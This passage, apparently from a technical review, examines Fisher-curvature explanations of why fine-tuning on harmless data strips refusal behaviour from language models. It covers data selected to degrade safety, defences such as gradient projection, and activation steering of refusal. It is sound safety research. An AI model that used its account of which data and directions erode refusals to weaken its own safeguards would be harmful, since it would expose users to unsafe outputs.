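| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

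When all the weights could change, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to the openly harmful data, while the summaries, random instructions and mathematics scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca set, whose scores didn't clearly differ from the harmless data. Springer and colleagues suggest that this happened because random compression added noise, or because Alpaca is more varied than the other datasets.

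This exception matters more than one failure out of seven would suggest, because the selected Alpaca set is the case the theory is supposed to explain. It is the only set that both looks harmless and was chosen because it damages safety. A reader could have guessed that the financial and medical sets were risky, since they contain harmful advice. Mathematics training is also a problem for the theory, because it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, close to the effect of bad advice, even though Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of the harmless datasets as substantially lower.

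With LoRA, the overlap score didn't track harmfulness clearly in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new leading directions into the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable, or that curvature coupling is stronger under LoRA. They tested neither explanation. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, so this limits the score's practical use. Computing the score also requires the finished weight change, so developers can use it to flag a model before testing its replies, but not to predict safety loss before training.

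The score grows with the square of the weight change, so a dataset that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction gets four times the score. Some of the score's success could therefore come from harmful data causing larger changes. Comparing the score with the squared length of $\Delta W$, and with the same formula using a Fisher matrix computed on harmless text, would show how much the safety directions contribute.

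Some rival explanations don't rely on curvature. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training by moving the weights along a persistent direction set by large updates early in training. This explanation predicts damage from the model's training history. Comparing it with the Fisher explanation would require fine-tuning runs for which the historical direction and the Fisher directions give different predictions.

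### A flatter model that still loses its refusals

Guo and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave some copies extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Afterwards, these copies complied with no requests from a standard set of harmful prompts. Fine-tuning all their weights on 100 random Alpaca instructions raised compliance to 60–86% in Llama and 68–72% in Qwen.

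Before the extra safety training, Guo and colleagues calculated an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, once using 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the answers and once using the 100 science questions mentioned earlier. The leading direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for safety and 27.1% for science, and the leading five accounted for 65.7% and 51.6%. The gap was widest in the second-to-last layer, at 71.8% against 22.3%. The difference was much smaller under a rule that counts the eigenvalues above a threshold, which gave 8 important directions for safety and 11 for science. As explained above, refusals with similar wording could produce this concentration on their own.

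The extra safety training lowered the largest safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it near the output. In the last layer, the largest safety eigenvalue of the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that a fragile pathway in the last layers no longer turns this detection into refusal.

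The science comparison used a different pair of models, one trained on science questions and the same model after fine-tuning. Measuring both Fisher matrices in the same model would be a better control. Sharpness measured after fine-tuning shows how vulnerable the model has become to further changes, but to explain the safety already lost, Guo and colleagues would need to show that the last layer sharpened before refusal collapsed. Measurements at intermediate steps could show this.

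Their evidence that fine-tuning damages safety far more than general ability is uneven. In the Llama model with more safety training, full fine-tuning on 100 examples also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.1% to 47.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing. In the matching Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%. The loss was also clearly selective in the original Llama chat model. After LoRA training on 5,000 instructions, it complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%.

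Guo and colleagues also challenge the idea that particular training examples cause the damage through conflicting gradients. In the original Llama model, training on random instructions raised harmful compliance to 76.2%, and training on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data still raised it to 52.7%. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a larger contrast, in which 100 selected harmless examples gave an attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for random ones. The two experiments used different models and training settings, and the large MMLU losses in Guo and colleagues' experiment suggest that their training changed the models more drastically. Gradient direction may matter most when training is gentle enough that random examples leave refusal mostly intact.

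### What patching and recovery add

To test the role of the last layers, Guo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a harmful prompt through the fine-tuned model, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the corresponding vector from the safety-trained model, and measured how the model scored refusing and complying words at the start of the reply. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

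That number is weak evidence of where the damage occurred, because we would expect a result close to 100% in any case. Only a normalisation step and the final matrix follow the last layer, so copying the whole vector at that point copies nearly everything that determines the next word. Guo and colleagues' finding that the effect of patching grew in later layers is more useful, but changes spread over many layers would produce the same pattern. Swapping the weights of one layer at a time between the two models would better identify which layers cause the collapse.

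Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning guard models on harmless data changed activations mostly in the last third of the layers. A similar caution applies to this finding because each layer adds to the residual stream, so small changes throughout the network can build up into a large difference near the end.

The evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests is stronger. Decoding the residual stream at intermediate layers with the model's output matrix showed that scores for refusing words still rose in the fine-tuned model, but scores for complying words rose earlier and higher. After the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the more heavily safety-trained Llama model,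 without changing any weights. In the model trained on 256 safety examples, the phrase cut it only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

A model could also reach zero harmful compliance by refusing almost everything. Tests on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether a few examples restore the model's original judgement about which requests are harmful or only its tendency to refuse. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning doesn't erase safety. They report that the loss on harmful content keeps its geometric structure after fine-tuning, and infer that safe behaviour has moved to less influential regions of parameter space.

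### Is an aligned model sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues describe alignment as sitting in sharply curved directions, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training flattens the model. These claims differ partly because Springer and colleagues compare directions within one model, where a few are much sharper than the rest, whereas Guo and colleagues compare the same model before and after extra safety training. A model's sharpest direction can become a hundred times flatter and still be far sharper than its other directions.

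The choice of answers used to compute the Fisher matrix could also explain much of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues took their 100 harmful prompts and refusals from the safety training data. Once a model has learned to reproduce such refusals, the empirical Fisher shrinks far more than the true one. In the earlier two-weight model, raising the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the empirical Fisher 100-fold and the true Fisher 9-fold. The hundredfold flattening could therefore mostly reflect how well the model learned its training answers.

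Springer and colleagues used safe replies from a general dataset, which the models might have worded differently. Suppose a model always refuses, using one wording with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01. If the dataset contains the likely wording, the empirical curvature factor is 0.0001. If it contains the unlikely one, the factor is 0.98, nearly 10,000 times as large. The true factor is 0.0099 in both cases. Two research groups using different datasets could therefore disagree about whether the same model is flat or sharp, even though how easily it stops refusing hasn't changed.

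The late re-sharpening is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the estimator. A model that becomes less certain of its refusals has larger error signals, so an 11.2-fold rise in empirical curvature could correspond to only about a 3.3-fold rise in true curvature. But larger error signals alone would raise the curvature in every layer, and Guo and colleagues found that it fell in the middle layers. The estimator may therefore exaggerate the size of the change without fully explaining where it occurs. Repeating the measurement with answers sampled from each model, on harmful prompts that were not in the training data, would largely show how much of the change is due to the estimator.

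Even a model with truly low curvature can lose its refusals, because the Fisher matrix describes only small changes. If a model refuses with probability 0.99, lowering its refusal score by 4.6 brings that probability to 0.5. The quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of about 0.10 nats, but the exact value is 0.64. Low curvature at the start means that the first small steps do little harm, but a full fine-tuning run can still make the model unsafe.

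### Protecting the sensitive directions

*SafeAnchor* offers a more practical test. If the leading Fisher directions matter for refusal, then preventing fine-tuning from using them should preserve it. The method calculates an empirical Fisher matrix for each layer's LoRA weights from 500 safety examples, and keeps enough eigenvectors to hold 90% of the total, which takes about eight per layer. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of the task gradient $g$ that lies along these eigenvectors $V$:

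$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

The full method relaxes this constraint in layers that seem less important to safety. It also penalises changes in the model's replies to the safety examples, recalculates the directions after each task, and repeats some safety training if refusals fall too far.

The experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B chat models on medicine, law and programming in turn. The safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The task score summarises performance in the three domains. SafeGrad, one of the baselines, removes the part of each update that conflicts with a safety gradient.

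| Method | Llama safety | Llama tasks | Mistral safety | Mistral tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 88.7 | 40.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 65.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| *SafeAnchor* | 85.2 | 61.4 | 82.6 | 63.8 |

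Most of the benefit comes from the projection. In Llama, strict projection alone raised the safety score from 44.2 to 79.6 but lowered the task score from 62.5 to 58.3. Relaxing the projection in some layers raised the scores to 82.4 for safety and 60.8 for tasks. Together, the penalty and the repeated safety training added less than 3 points to the safety score. The projection result is the best evidence in these studies that a small set of Fisher directions matters for safety during fine-tuning, and it comes from LoRA, where the overlap score failed.

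This result is weaker evidence that the directions are specific to safety. The 500 examples included harmless prompts with helpful replies as well as refusals, so the Fisher matrix covers ordinary helpfulness too. *SafeAnchor* doesn't report a control that protects other directions. Protecting the eight leading directions from harmless prompts alone would be a much more informative control than protecting eight random directions, which in a layer with 131,072 LoRA weights would remove only about 0.006% of the gradient's squared length on average. If the harmless-prompt directions preserved refusal equally well, the method would be protecting generally important directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues' results for weight changes might suggest.

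Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The method is supposed to repeat safety training whenever a run falls below 95% of its original score, a threshold the appendix gives as 86.8. Every repair reportedly succeeded, yet the final average is 85.2. The threshold applies to a refusal rate and the final score is a composite, so the two could differ, but the appendix uses 91.4 as the starting value for both.

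*SafeAnchor* also measures how far the sensitive directions turn, which complicates the fourth-power argument. The average cosine between the protected directions before and after a task was 0.91 for medicine, 0.89 for law and 0.87 for programming. Over all three tasks it was 0.82, a turn of about 35 degrees, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. If a sensitive direction turns that far and the method still protects only the old one, an update along the new direction keeps about a third of its effect. In the experiments, leaving out the recalculation of the protected directions lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1.

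These cosines probably understate how much the directions turn in ordinary fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* merges the old directions with the new ones after each task, which makes successive sets more alike, and its projection limits the changes that might turn them. The measurement also covers only one type of attention matrix. Recalculating the Fisher matrix at several points during unprotected fine-tuning would give a fairer estimate and show whether the directions turn fast enough to cancel the drift or too slowly to matter.

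## Measuring curvature in activation space

The Fisher matrices described so far measure how a model's output responds to changes in its weights. Researchers can also calculate a Fisher matrix for changes in a layer's activations, and this matrix is far smaller. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream at each token position, so the Fisher matrix at one position has 16.8 million entries, few enough to store. But activations depend on the prompt, so each prompt has its own matrix.

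### From the output back to an earlier layer

Let $\lambda$ be the vector after the last layer, and let $w_y$ be the row of the output matrix that gives token $y$ its score. The gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to $\lambda$ is $w_y-\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average of the rows weighted by the token probabilities $p(y)$. The Fisher matrix for $\lambda$ is therefore the covariance of the rows:

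$$H=\sum_y p(y)\,(w_y-\bar w)(w_y-\bar w)^\top$$

As with weights, a small move $\Delta\lambda$ changes the output by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\,\Delta\lambda^\top H\,\Delta\lambda$. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that this quantity is half the variance of the changes in the token scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change.

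The layers between an earlier activation $h$ and the output turn $h$ into $\lambda$. Let the Jacobian $J$ contain the rate at which each coordinate of $\lambda$ changes with each coordinate of $h$. A small step $\delta h$ then moves $\lambda$ by about $J\,\delta h$, and substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h, \qquad G=J^\top H J$$

Researchers call $G$ the pullback Fisher metric because it carries the output's Fisher information back to the earlier layer.

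Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and the model refuses with log-odds $2a+0.1b$. At a refusal probability of 0.5, the Fisher information for the log-odds is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The Jacobian is (2, 0.1), so

$$G = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}2\\0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.05\\0.05&0.0025\end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 along $a$ changes the output by 0.005 nats, 400 times as much as the 0.0000125 nats from an equal step along $b$. The log-odds respond only 20 times as strongly to $a$ as to $b$, but the divergence depends on the square of that response.

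A flat direction can still matter to the model's decisions, because curvature measures the effect of a step of fixed length, not how far real activations move. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 0.5 along $a$ and by 10 along $b$, each coordinate adds 1 to the difference in log-odds. Like a safety Fisher matrix for weights, $G$ also counts every change in the output, including changes in how the model words a refusal.

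### Checking the prediction

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula directly on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In each model, Picozzi made small changes to activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, for 99 cases in total. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no parameter fitted to the results. This is strong evidence that $G$ is correct for small steps and for the next token.

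As with weight changes, the formula is unreliable for larger steps. In the two-coordinate example, it predicts that a step of 2 along $a$ will change the output by 2 nats, but the true change is 1.32.

Changing the next token also affects the rest of the reply, because the model reads that token when it chooses later ones. Entesari and colleagues analyse this problem for steering vectors added just before the output matrix, where $J$ is the identity. They use the Fisher matrix to penalise steering that changes the output too much, and prove that the gradient of this penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence for the whole reply, up to an error that grows with the square of the steering vectors' size. The error bound sums contributions from every position, and part of it grows with the square root of the vocabulary size. For a long reply, the guarantee therefore applies only to very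 small steps.

### The least disruptive direction

Once $G$ is known, researchers can look for the step that changes one behaviour while changing the output as little as possible. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, solve this problem for a concept score whose gradient at $h$ is $q$. They minimise $\tfrac12\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h$ among all steps that change the score by a chosen amount $\rho$, so that $q^\top\delta h=\rho$. At the minimum, $G\,\delta h$ must be proportional to $q$, which gives

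$$\delta h^* = \frac{\rho\; G^{\dagger}q}{q^\top G^{\dagger}q}$$

If the model's only choice is whether to refuse, this formula offers no advantage, because a step of 0.1 along $a$ and a step of 2 along $b$ both raise the log-odds of refusal by 0.2 and change the output equally. The choice of direction matters when the activations also control something else. Suppose $a$ also determines whether the reply is formal or casual, with log-odds $3a$ and a probability of 0.5. Following the gradient (2, 0.1) until the refusal log-odds rise by 0.2 then changes the output by 0.0162 nats, mostly by changing the tone. The formula gives the step (0, 2), which changes the output by only 0.005 nats and does not change the tone.

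However, that step is 20 times as long. Long steps along flat directions are risky because $G$ describes only small changes, and because later layers may receive activations unlike any they normally process. Real models have many directions with almost no curvature, so researchers add a damping constant to every eigenvalue of $G$ before inverting the matrix. This limits the length of the step but gives up some of the benefit. In the example, damping of 1% of the largest eigenvalue, Picozzi's typical choice, raises the change in output to 0.0131 nats. The effect of damping also depends on the coordinates used for the activations.

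### What *FishBack* does in large models

Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they computed only products of $G$ with chosen vectors $v$. They estimated $Jv$ from two partial forward passes, starting at $h+\varepsilon v$ and $h-\varepsilon v$, multiplied the result by an approximation of $H$ based on the 1,000 most probable tokens, and applied $J^\top$ with one backward pass. They recovered the 50 leading eigenvectors of $G$ from 140 such products. They steered in 30 steps, updating $H$ and $q$ but keeping $J$ fixed throughout.

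The approximation keeps only the directions of highest curvature and solves for the step within them, so it can't use the flattest directions, which the exact formula tends to weight more heavily.

The steps that Wang and colleagues applied also differ from their formula. To ensure that every step moved the concept, they fixed the step's cosine with $q$ at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models, and used the formula's solution only for the rest of the step. But in the larger models, the solution's median cosine with $q$ was already between 0.68 and 0.87, so this rule usually made the step less aligned with $q$. The proof of least disruption doesn't cover these modified steps, so the case for them rests on the experiments.

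The experiments used three verb forms, changing "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Each method had to raise the probability of the new form to the same level, and Wang and colleagues measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens shifted. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's shift to *FishBack*'s. It covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

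| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two single prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Gradient $q$ without the Fisher correction | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five other methods, chosen case by case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The comparison with the uncorrected gradient is the most informative because the two methods differ only in the use of $G$. The Jacobian $J$ also matters. When Wang and colleagues applied $H$ without it at the earlier layers, unrelated tokens in GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B shifted 1.35 to 3.56 times as much as with the full metric.

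The benefit mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models, where only 1 of 18 comparisons in Llama and 2 of 18 in Qwen were statistically significant. The table also leaves out cases where either method failed to reach the required level. In Qwen, *FishBack* reached 68 to 75% of its targets, depending on the layer, while the uncorrected gradient reached 23 to 36%.

Picozzi tested the same idea more widely, using $G$ to predict how much less a corrected step would disturb the output than an uncorrected one. Across 3,515 measurements, the median advantage was 97% of the predicted value. The prediction was less accurate for larger interventions, as the average fell from 92% of the predicted advantage for the smallest to 76% for those ten times as large.

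### What a safety version would need

*FishBack* has shown its advantage on verb forms but not on a safety behaviour. A verb form is usually a single token, and it is clear which other tokens should keep their probabilities. Refusal changes the whole reply, so there is no obvious set of tokens to protect when the prompt is harmful. The model's answers to harmless prompts should stay the same, but a metric computed on the harmful prompt doesn't measure whether they do.

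Picozzi's reusable updates come closer. Picozzi averaged $G$ over four reference prompts on which the output should stay the same, and calculated a single activation change from four other prompts. Picozzi then tested the change on eight new prompts for each of two goals, preferring true answers and avoiding sycophantic ones. In four small models, the average preference moved in the intended direction in all 24 settings. When matched for effect on the four prompts used to calculate the change, the updates altered the reference replies about a third to a sixth as much as uncorrected updates did.

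For refusal, harmless requests could serve as the reference prompts, but the test would need to be stricter in two ways. Picozzi measured disturbance on the same four prompts used to build the metric, which doesn't show that other prompts are protected. Picozzi also measured preferences as relative probabilities of fixed answers, which doesn't show what the models would have written.

### The steering Hessian

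Curvature can also be used to edit an existing steering vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, start with a difference of means $v$ from 20 pairs of prompts and add it to one layer at strength $\alpha$. Their loss is the negative log-probability of a single target token $y$ at the start of the reply, averaged over prompts:

$$L(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \log p(y\mid x,\; h+\alpha v)$$

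For refusal, the target token is "I", as in "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to $v$. Like the Hessian of a training loss, it consists of a Fisher term and a second term that depends on the target:

$$H_{\text{steer}} = \alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,G_x + \sum_j (p_j-t_j)\,\nabla^2 z_j\Big]$$

where $G_x$ is the pullback Fisher metric for prompt $x$ at the steered activation, $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $t_j$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. Some eigenvalues can be negative, so Azizi and colleagues rank directions by the absolute size of their eigenvalues, and call the top 15 sharp.

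They estimate these directions with 40 steps of Lanczos iteration on 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer. Twelve prompts may be too few. In Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that the curvature for one prompt was concentrated in about five directions, so three or four unusual prompts could account for all 15 directions. The split-sample check described earlier would show whether the directions are stable.

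Sharp removal projects these 15 directions out of the steering vector itself, leaving a "cleaned" vector. For example, if the steering vector is (1, 5) and the sharp direction is (1, 0), the cleaned vector is (0, 5). It has lost only 4% of its squared length, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.98. The real vectors lost 1 to 5% of their squared length.

### Do sharp directions reverse behaviour?

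Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for 36 conditions. They report that steering along the sharp part of the vector reversed the intended behaviour in every condition. They base this on the "anti-steer rate", the share of inputs on which the target token ends up less likely than a token that signals the opposite behaviour. This rate ranged from 53% to 100%.

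This rate doesn't measure reversal, because it doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one. Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.1 and the opposing token 0.3. If steering changes these to 0.2 and 0.25, it has shifted the model in the intended direction, but the input still counts as anti-steered. A vector with no effect would have the same rate as the unsteered model.

Random vectors had anti-steer rates of 60 to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were no higher than 86%. The rates for refusal in Qwen and Llama were above that range, at 97 to 100%. Subtracting the unsteered model's score on each input would show how much of each rate comes from steering.

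Using a single target token is another weakness, because "I" can begin "I'd be happy to help" as easily as "I can't help", and some refusals begin with other words. Azizi and colleagues repeated one sycophancy condition with six to eight tokens on each side. The new sharp subspace agreed only partially with the original, with an average cosine of 0.61 (an angle of about 52 degrees), though they call the result robust. They did not report this check for refusal.

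Another, more basic reason to doubt that curvature identifies directions opposed to a behaviour is that curvature is the same in both directions along a line. In the two-coordinate example, a step one way along the sharp coordinate $a$ raises refusal, while a step the other way lowers it. The first term of the steering Hessian also doesn't depend on the target token, so sharp directions are mostly directions along which the output changes a lot, whatever the behaviour.

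The test also pushed much harder along these directions than the original vector does. The sharp part has 10 to 22% of the vector's length, and Azizi and colleagues rescaled it before steering. If they restored the original length, they made it 4.5 to 10 times as large. Such a strong push is likely to disrupt the model's output. At the highest strength, 70 to 100% of the replies in the refusal test were incoherent. At lower strengths, steering with the sharp part made Qwen and Llama refuse 95 to 97% of a set of harmless prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it reverses refusal.

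### Refusal before and after sharp removal

The practical results are more promising. Azizi and colleagues compared full replies in 25 conditions covering sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, and the cleaned vector did better than the original in all of them. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests when steered towards refusal, and the ranges cover the layers tested. The researchers scored Qwen's and Llama's replies using keywords and a small classifier. For Mistral, they tested one layer and used another language model to judge the replies.

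| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | After sharp removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 68% | 88% |

Keyword scoring gave unsteered Mistral a refusal rate of only 12%, because the model often refused without using the expected phrases. The keyword scores in the table may also be too low for Qwen and Llama, since in the study's adversarial experiment a judge model rated both as refusing over 90% of harmful requests when unsteered.

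The gains in Qwen and Llama are large partly because the original vectors worked so badly. Other results from Azizi and colleagues suggest that the steering was too strong, though they attribute the poor performance to vectors that point the wrong way. In a separate test at the same layer of Qwen, the original vector produced 92% refusals, not 44%. At a fifth of the strength used for the table, it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4% to 16%, as a vector that promotes refusal would. Reversing its sign gave 68% refusals of harmful requests, compared with 78% without steering. Strong steering therefore lowered the measured refusal rate in both directions.

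The vectors may also have been poor estimates of the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity with directions found by the method of Arditi and colleagues was only 0.01 in Qwen and 0.20 in Llama. That method averages over more prompts and selects directions by their effect on refusal. The directions it found produced 100% refusals with no sharp removal.

Sharp removal may work mainly by weakening an overly strong intervention. Azizi and colleagues found that the original vector changed Llama's next-token probabilities by about 19 nats at each position. A change that large leaves little of the model's normal behaviour intact and is far outside the range where a second-order formula is reliable. The cleaned vector changed the output a quarter to a third as much.

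A small part of the vector clearly matters, since removing only the sharpest direction raised refusal in one Qwen condition from 44% to 90%. But reducing the strength of the original vector might have done the same. A fair test would adjust the strengths of the original and cleaned vectors so that both change the output by the same number of nats, then compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests. At equal strength in Qwen, the cleaned vector did somewhat better on harmless prompts, with 11% refusals against 16% for the original. In Llama, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 11 to 12% with either vector and without steering.

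## How variance, curvature and weight-change directions compare

In the same model, the directions of greatest variance, the directions of highest curvature and the main directions of a weight change can all differ, since they measure different things. Variance shows how activations differ between prompts, curvature shows how much the output would respond to a change in weights or activations, and a weight change shows what training altered. The three are connected, because the curvature of a layer's weights depends on the size of its input activations and the curvature at its output.

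### From activation curvature to weight curvature

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get the output $s = Wa$. As before, the error signal $e$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$. Martens and Grosse (2015), who introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, start from the fact that the gradient for $W$ is the outer product $e\,a^\top$. The slope along a weight change $D$ is then $e^\top D a$, and the Fisher curvature along $D$ is the average squared slope:

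$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e^\top D a)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\left[(Da)^\top G_x\,(Da)\right], \qquad G_x = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[e\,e^\top\right]$$

Here $G_x$, the pullback Fisher metric at the layer's output, averages over the tokens $y$ that the model might produce after prompt $x$. The weight change moves the layer's output by $Da$, and $G_x$ converts that movement into a change in the model's predictions. At a single token position, this is exact for small changes.

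K-FAC adds the assumption that the inputs and error signals are independent. For a change $D = uv^\top$, which reads the input along $v$ and writes to the output along $u$, the curvature then splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(v^\top a)^2\; u^\top G_x u\right] \;\approx\; (v^\top A v)\,(u^\top B u), \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad B = \mathbb{E}_x[G_x]$$

A weight direction is therefore sharp when the layer's inputs are large along $v$ and the model's predictions are sensitive to changes along $u$. An uncentred SVD of the inputs finds the eigenvectors of $A$, which match the principal components only if the average input is zero.

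For example, let the average squared inputs be 100 and 1, and let the curvatures at the two outputs be 1 and 0.01. The weight from the large input to the sensitive output has curvature 100, and the weight from the small input to the insensitive output has curvature 0.01. The other two weights, from the large input to the insensitive output and from the small input to the sensitive output, both have curvature 1. A Fisher score for weights is therefore the same for both, while $A$ and $B$ show which weight has the large input and which has the sensitive output.

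The split is exact for biases. Martens and Grosse treat a bias as a weight whose input is always 1, so its curvature is $u^\top B u$. Adding a fixed steering vector is equivalent to changing the bias, so at a single token position the vector's parameter curvature equals its average activation curvature.

### Where the split fails

Martens and Grosse call the independence assumption a major approximation that probably never holds exactly in a realistic network. They show that the approximation's error depends on higher-order statistics, which are zero if the inputs and error signals jointly follow a bell curve. When the replies come from the model, the error signals average to zero for every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the inputs. If the two also jointly follow a bell curve, being uncorrelated makes them independent. This argument doesn't apply to the empirical Fisher, because error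 signals on a dataset's answers need not average to zero.

In a model that refuses, activations and error signals are probably dependent. The error signals are small on prompts the model refuses confidently and larger where it is unsure. If the uncertain prompts also have distinctive activations, as disguised harmful requests might, K-FAC pairs their large error signals with the activations of all the other prompts. Computing $A$ and $B$ separately for each kind of prompt and then adding the products would preserve some of the dependence.

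Another error arises because the model applies the same weight matrix at every token. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) shows that the exact curvature includes interactions between tokens, while the Kronecker form keeps only each token's interaction with itself. Suppose a weight receives the input 1 at two tokens, with error signals of 1 and −1. The gradients cancel, so changing the weight has no effect to first order, but adding the two squared gradients gives a curvature of 2. Attention makes such interactions likely in a transformer, because the computation at later tokens uses information from earlier ones.

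### Does low rank carry over?

Researchers have found refusal directions that occupy only a few dimensions of activation space. Springer and colleagues argue in an appendix that such findings imply a low-rank Fisher matrix for the weights. For a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, they assume that the outputs on alignment examples span only $r$ dimensions and that the error signals lie in the same $r$-dimensional subspace. Each gradient combines an error signal from this subspace with an input that could point in any direction, so the empirical Fisher matrix has rank at most $rd$.

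The proof is correct, but it relies only on the assumption about error signals. The bound would be the same if the activations varied in every direction. The argument therefore requires evidence that the predictions are sensitive to only a few directions, which means that $B$ has low rank. Evidence that activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ along a few directions isn't enough.

The bound is also loose. With $r = 10$ and $d = 4{,}096$, it allows 40,960 sensitive directions. That is only 0.24% of the matrix's 16.8 million dimensions, but far more than the handful people usually mean when they call safety low-dimensional. If $W$ is invertible, the assumption about the outputs would lower the bound on the rank to $r^2$, or 100, because the inputs would also span only $r$ dimensions.

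Wang and colleagues expect sensitivity to be low-rank for a single prompt because the model usually treats only a few next tokens as plausible, which puts most of the Fisher information at the output in a low-dimensional subspace. But different prompts can have different sensitive directions, so a hundred prompts with five each could have as many as 500 in total.

### Measuring the angles between subspaces

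Two directions in the same space have one angle between them, while two subspaces have several. Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the matrix of dot products:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_1^\top Q_2)$$

The largest singular value is the cosine of the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the cosine for the closest pair at right angles to the first pair, and so on. Suppose one plane contains the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the other contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0 and 53 degrees.

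Some studies report only the smallest angle. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) defines the orientation between subspaces in vision networks this way. In the example, the smallest angle is zero even though the planes are different, because they share a line. The average cosine, 0.8, takes all the angles into account. The overlap score used earlier for weight changes is the average squared cosine, here 0.68. Its chance level depends on the number of dimensions in the same way.

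### Comparing a weight change with an activation direction

Principal angles can only compare directions in the same space. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an activation direction has 4,096 entries and a weight direction has 16.8 million, so the cosine between them is undefined. Researchers first have to convert the weight change into a direction in activation space, and there is more than one way to do this.

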